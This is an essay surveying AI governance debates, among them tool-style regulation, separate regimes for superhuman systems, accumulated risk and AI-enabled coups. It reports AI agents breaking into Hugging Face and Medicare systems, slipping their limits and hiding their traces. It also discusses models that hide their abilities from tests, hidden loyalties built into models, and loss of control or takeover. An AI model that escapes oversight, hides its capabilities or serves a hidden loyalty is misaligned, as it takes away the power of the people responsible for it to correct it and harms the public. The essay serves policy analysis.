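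In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain why they prefer this to restriction. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal political process. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors and even military force, and these efforts worked at least partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck for AI, since the core methods are well known and rival states can match leading models within months. Supporters of computing limits would answer that advanced chips are a bottleneck, at least for now.

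The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of safety. As they summarise Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience is suited to such surprises. They also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption protects people from losing their jobs overnight but not from being hacked.

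The attack on Hugging Face was a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Slow adoption protected nobody, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. In AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. A year earlier they had written that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. They now say that control is not a solved problem and needs research, usable tools and changes inside companies. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

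They still see the incidents as mainly a security failure. They argue that known methods would have prevented the attack, and that people discovered such agents when they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This supports their view that danger will grow gradually enough for people to respond. The Medicare break-in supports it less well, since OpenAI took about two months to notice what its agent had done.

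Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to see past the next few decades. They expect later developments to be easier to plan for as they get closer, and they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues against waiting and says people should prepare for risks even when they are speculative or distant. The forecasters are right if preparing for a risk takes longer than the time between the first warning and the risk itself.

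### AGI as an illusion

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, rejects AGI as a category. In *The Myth of AGI*, he traces the fear of AGI to three linked fallacies. The first is that a machine can have a "general" intelligence at all. The second is anthropomorphism, which leads people to credit machines with goals and a wish to survive. The third is that superior intelligence would give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. A machine needs chips, electricity and money, which people own and can refuse to supply. Mueller concludes that the idea of AGI distracts governments from real problems of digital policy.

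Farrell and Shalizi (2026) also object, in *AI as Social Technology*, that many predictions describe AGI less as a technology than as alchemy that will remove the faults of human institutions. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face attack steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

Mueller's first two points don't settle much. A regulator can worry about a system that does most jobs well without believing in a single quantity called general intelligence, and the argument that such a system would seek resources doesn't assume it has human-like desires. The point about physical and economic limits is much stronger, though Aguirre expects people to give such systems the access voluntarily.

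### A separate regime for superhuman systems

Tool governance assumes that people can trace harms, foresee what kinds will occur, judge the system's output and correct mistakes afterwards. Supporters of separate rules think the last assumption matters most. Hugging Face could repair most of what the agents did because they had no lasting control over anything the company needed. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials, tightened the controls on its servers and improved its alarms.

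In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that to shut down a rogue agent, people would have to trace the harmful act to that agent, find the hardware it runs on and the person responsible for it, and have a way to force that hardware off. The last step might fail if the agent were in a data centre abroad, even if everyone knew where it was.

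*Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI* (Hatta, 2025) shows how ordinary privacy rules could fail for AGI, which Hatta defines as systems that can improve or copy themselves. Privacy law is written for companies that decide what data to collect and ask for consent. A self-directed system might decide what to collect and keep, share it with other systems faster than people could follow, and spread copies across countries with different laws. Hatta concludes that some constraints must be built into the system because outside supervision alone would be too slow.

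Critics say nobody knows where such a regime should begin. In the list of their essays in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one as arguing that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. If that is right, there is no natural point for switching from one set of rules to another, and an arbitrary line would catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

Laws often draw lines across gradual changes. A driver just over the alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but the limit still prevents deaths. Lawmakers could likewise base a separate set of rules on whether a system can copy itself or whether its operators can still stop it, without defining AGI. But inspectors have no test that measures loss of control as directly as a breath test measures alcohol.

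### One scale with shared instruments

Researchers have often treated present and future harms as rival causes. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries differed from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he considered less serious for humanity's survival. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called this division a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), and wanted more attention to the connections between the two camps.

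Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes one such connection. On the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

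Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and household devices give attackers a way into power grids. Governments watch their citizens more closely, and when citizens resist, governments increase surveillance further. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilisation, but each makes the others harder to manage.

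Such damage can multiply. Suppose a country gets through a banking panic if emergency loans, the payment network or official statements that people believe are enough on their own to stop it. If each fails independently in 5% of panics, all three fail in one panic in 8,000 (0.05^3 = 0.000125). If hacking, automation and fake videos raise each failure rate to 30%, with no superintelligence involved, each safeguard still works most of the time, but all three fail in about one panic in 37 (0.3^3 = 0.027).

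If danger builds up like this, rules designed for today's harms also protect against the worst ones. A duty to report break-ins by agents helps protect the next hospital and gives researchers a record of how agents get past their limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) already grades such events, placing three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. Regulators could use a similar scale and attach stricter duties to each higher level instead of writing a second body of law.

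These instruments may fail for the most capable systems. Incident reports help only if someone still has the power to act on them, and tests work less well on a system that hides its abilities. Kasirzadeh also does not specify where the critical thresholds are, so a regulator could track many small harms without knowing how close society was to collapse.

Defenders of a single scale can reply that its highest level may include a ban. One score on the same test could then lead to a warning label and another to a halt in training. Such a scale would differ from a separate regime mainly in how it is administered. One agency would see both minor and serious failures, which could help it notice a pattern but could also lead it to give the rarest danger the lowest priority.

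### Who gives the orders

A superhuman system that always obeyed its operators would not cause a loss of control in the usual sense, because they could stop it at any time, but other people might not be able to stop the operators. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in their essay *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes how a small group could use AI to seize power.

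They start from the fact that rulers have always needed other people. A president who orders troops to fire on a crowd depends on hundreds of soldiers, any of whom may refuse, and on officials to keep the country running afterwards. AI systems that could do those jobs would make such people unnecessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could lead to a coup:

- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with systems that are openly loyal to them.
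- Someone builds a hidden loyalty into systems that everyone else believes are neutral, and perhaps into the later systems that these help to build.
- A few people get exclusive access to abilities that help with a coup, such as planning, persuasion or hacking.

Better control can make the first route easier. If ordered to fire, four hundred drones running the same obedient model will all do so, whereas some of four hundred soldiers might not. The same uniformity could also protect people, because all four hundred drones would refuse if the developers had trained the model to refuse such an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want models to follow rules against helping with coups. They also want audits for hidden loyalties, and they want several institutions to have access to powerful systems.

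Refusing an order is different from resisting shutdown, so a system that refuses its commander is not necessarily out of control. A drone that won't fire but lets its operator switch it off gives people two safeguards. It is harder to decide who should write the list of forbidden orders, especially when both sides in a crisis claim to be defending the constitution.

Arguments about such limits also arise over systems that are not superhuman. In an interview with Persuasion, the policy writer Dean Ball discussed a dispute over restrictions on using AI models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The American government generally needs a warrant to tap somebody's phone, and someone still has to listen to the recordings. An AI system that could listen to everything would remove the limit imposed by a shortage of staff, without any change in the law.

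This danger also complicates the case for a separate regime. If a government closes most companies' projects and keeps one for itself, there are fewer places where people could lose control of a system, but a few officials gain exclusive access to whatever that project produces. Narayanan and Kapoor object that restricting AI to a few organisations concentrates power.

### A sudden rise and a gradual one

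Suppose that over six weeks a model inside one company goes from being a good programmer to being better than the best experts in nearly every field. The public has never used it, so rules on products wouldn't yet apply, and no court would have a case. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such fast take-off scenarios, but they now support controls on internal agents, which would help if the company already had them. A separate regime would help most, but it would have to be in force already, since no legislature could write one in six weeks. An inspector already working inside the company might notice the change in time, but incident reports would come too late.

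The danger of a coup would also be greatest during those six weeks, when perhaps a few dozen people would know about the system and fewer could give it instructions. A rule requiring that several outside bodies have access would matter more than any rule about the model itself.

If the same rise instead takes twenty years, with every version in public use, nurses and judges learn what each version gets wrong, insurers set prices, and legislatures amend their laws. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a forum post written after President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, argued that society would take the risks seriously as they became visible. In this case, both rules written for tools and a scale that regulators adjust each year have time to work.

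A slow rise in AI capability can still end badly, because people might hand over one decision after another, as in "Control Inversion", without any single step causing alarm. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, another forum post, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if the gradual path ends with systems that can replace people in much of what they do. A slow rise is also a problem for a separate regime, because there may never be a dramatic moment when a government feels it must start one.

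### Comparing the two mistakes

A government that treats a tool as a superintelligence loses the tool's benefits, and sometimes protection too. When agents attacked Hugging Face, the company couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release, which was meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers but also kept them from Hugging Face.

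A government that treats a superintelligence as a tool might lose the power to correct anything. This is a far worse mistake than treating a tool as a superintelligence, but it doesn't justify every restriction. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a planned system would escape control and cause 1,000 units of harm. A ban that prevented this half the time would avert 5 units of harm on average (0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000). There is also a 99% chance that the system would be an ordinary tool, in which case the ban would forfeit 4 units of benefit, for an average loss of 3.96. The ban would therefore be worth having, but only by about 1 unit.

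Now suppose the ban exempts one government project, and this raises the chance of an equally bad permanent dictatorship by 0.2 percentage points. That adds another 2 units of harm, so the ban does more harm than good. Even someone who cares only about the worst outcomes can therefore oppose a restriction that makes another terrible outcome more likely.

The numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since 2024 that nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to base policy on them. If so, a government can't trust an estimate of zero any more than an estimate of 1%. It can still consider which mistake it could undo. It couldn't reverse a permanent loss of control, whereas Parliament can repeal a ban on a harmless tool next year. Even then, patients who needed the tool this year get nothing back, and a new agency may fight to keep its powers.

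Some measures are useful whether AI remains a tool or reaches human level or beyond. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, argues for keeping options open because AI could transform society within ten years and nobody knows which abilities or risks it will bring. A government can hire people who understand training runs, require companies to keep logs and report incidents, and practise stopping a system before it has to. If AI stays a tool, these measures will have used some money for salaries and some time for paperwork. Governments still have to choose, however, because inspectors who understand a training run can prevent a disaster only if they have the authority to stop it. *Radical Optionality*, which makes the same argument as LawAI at greater length, warns that delay has risks of its own.
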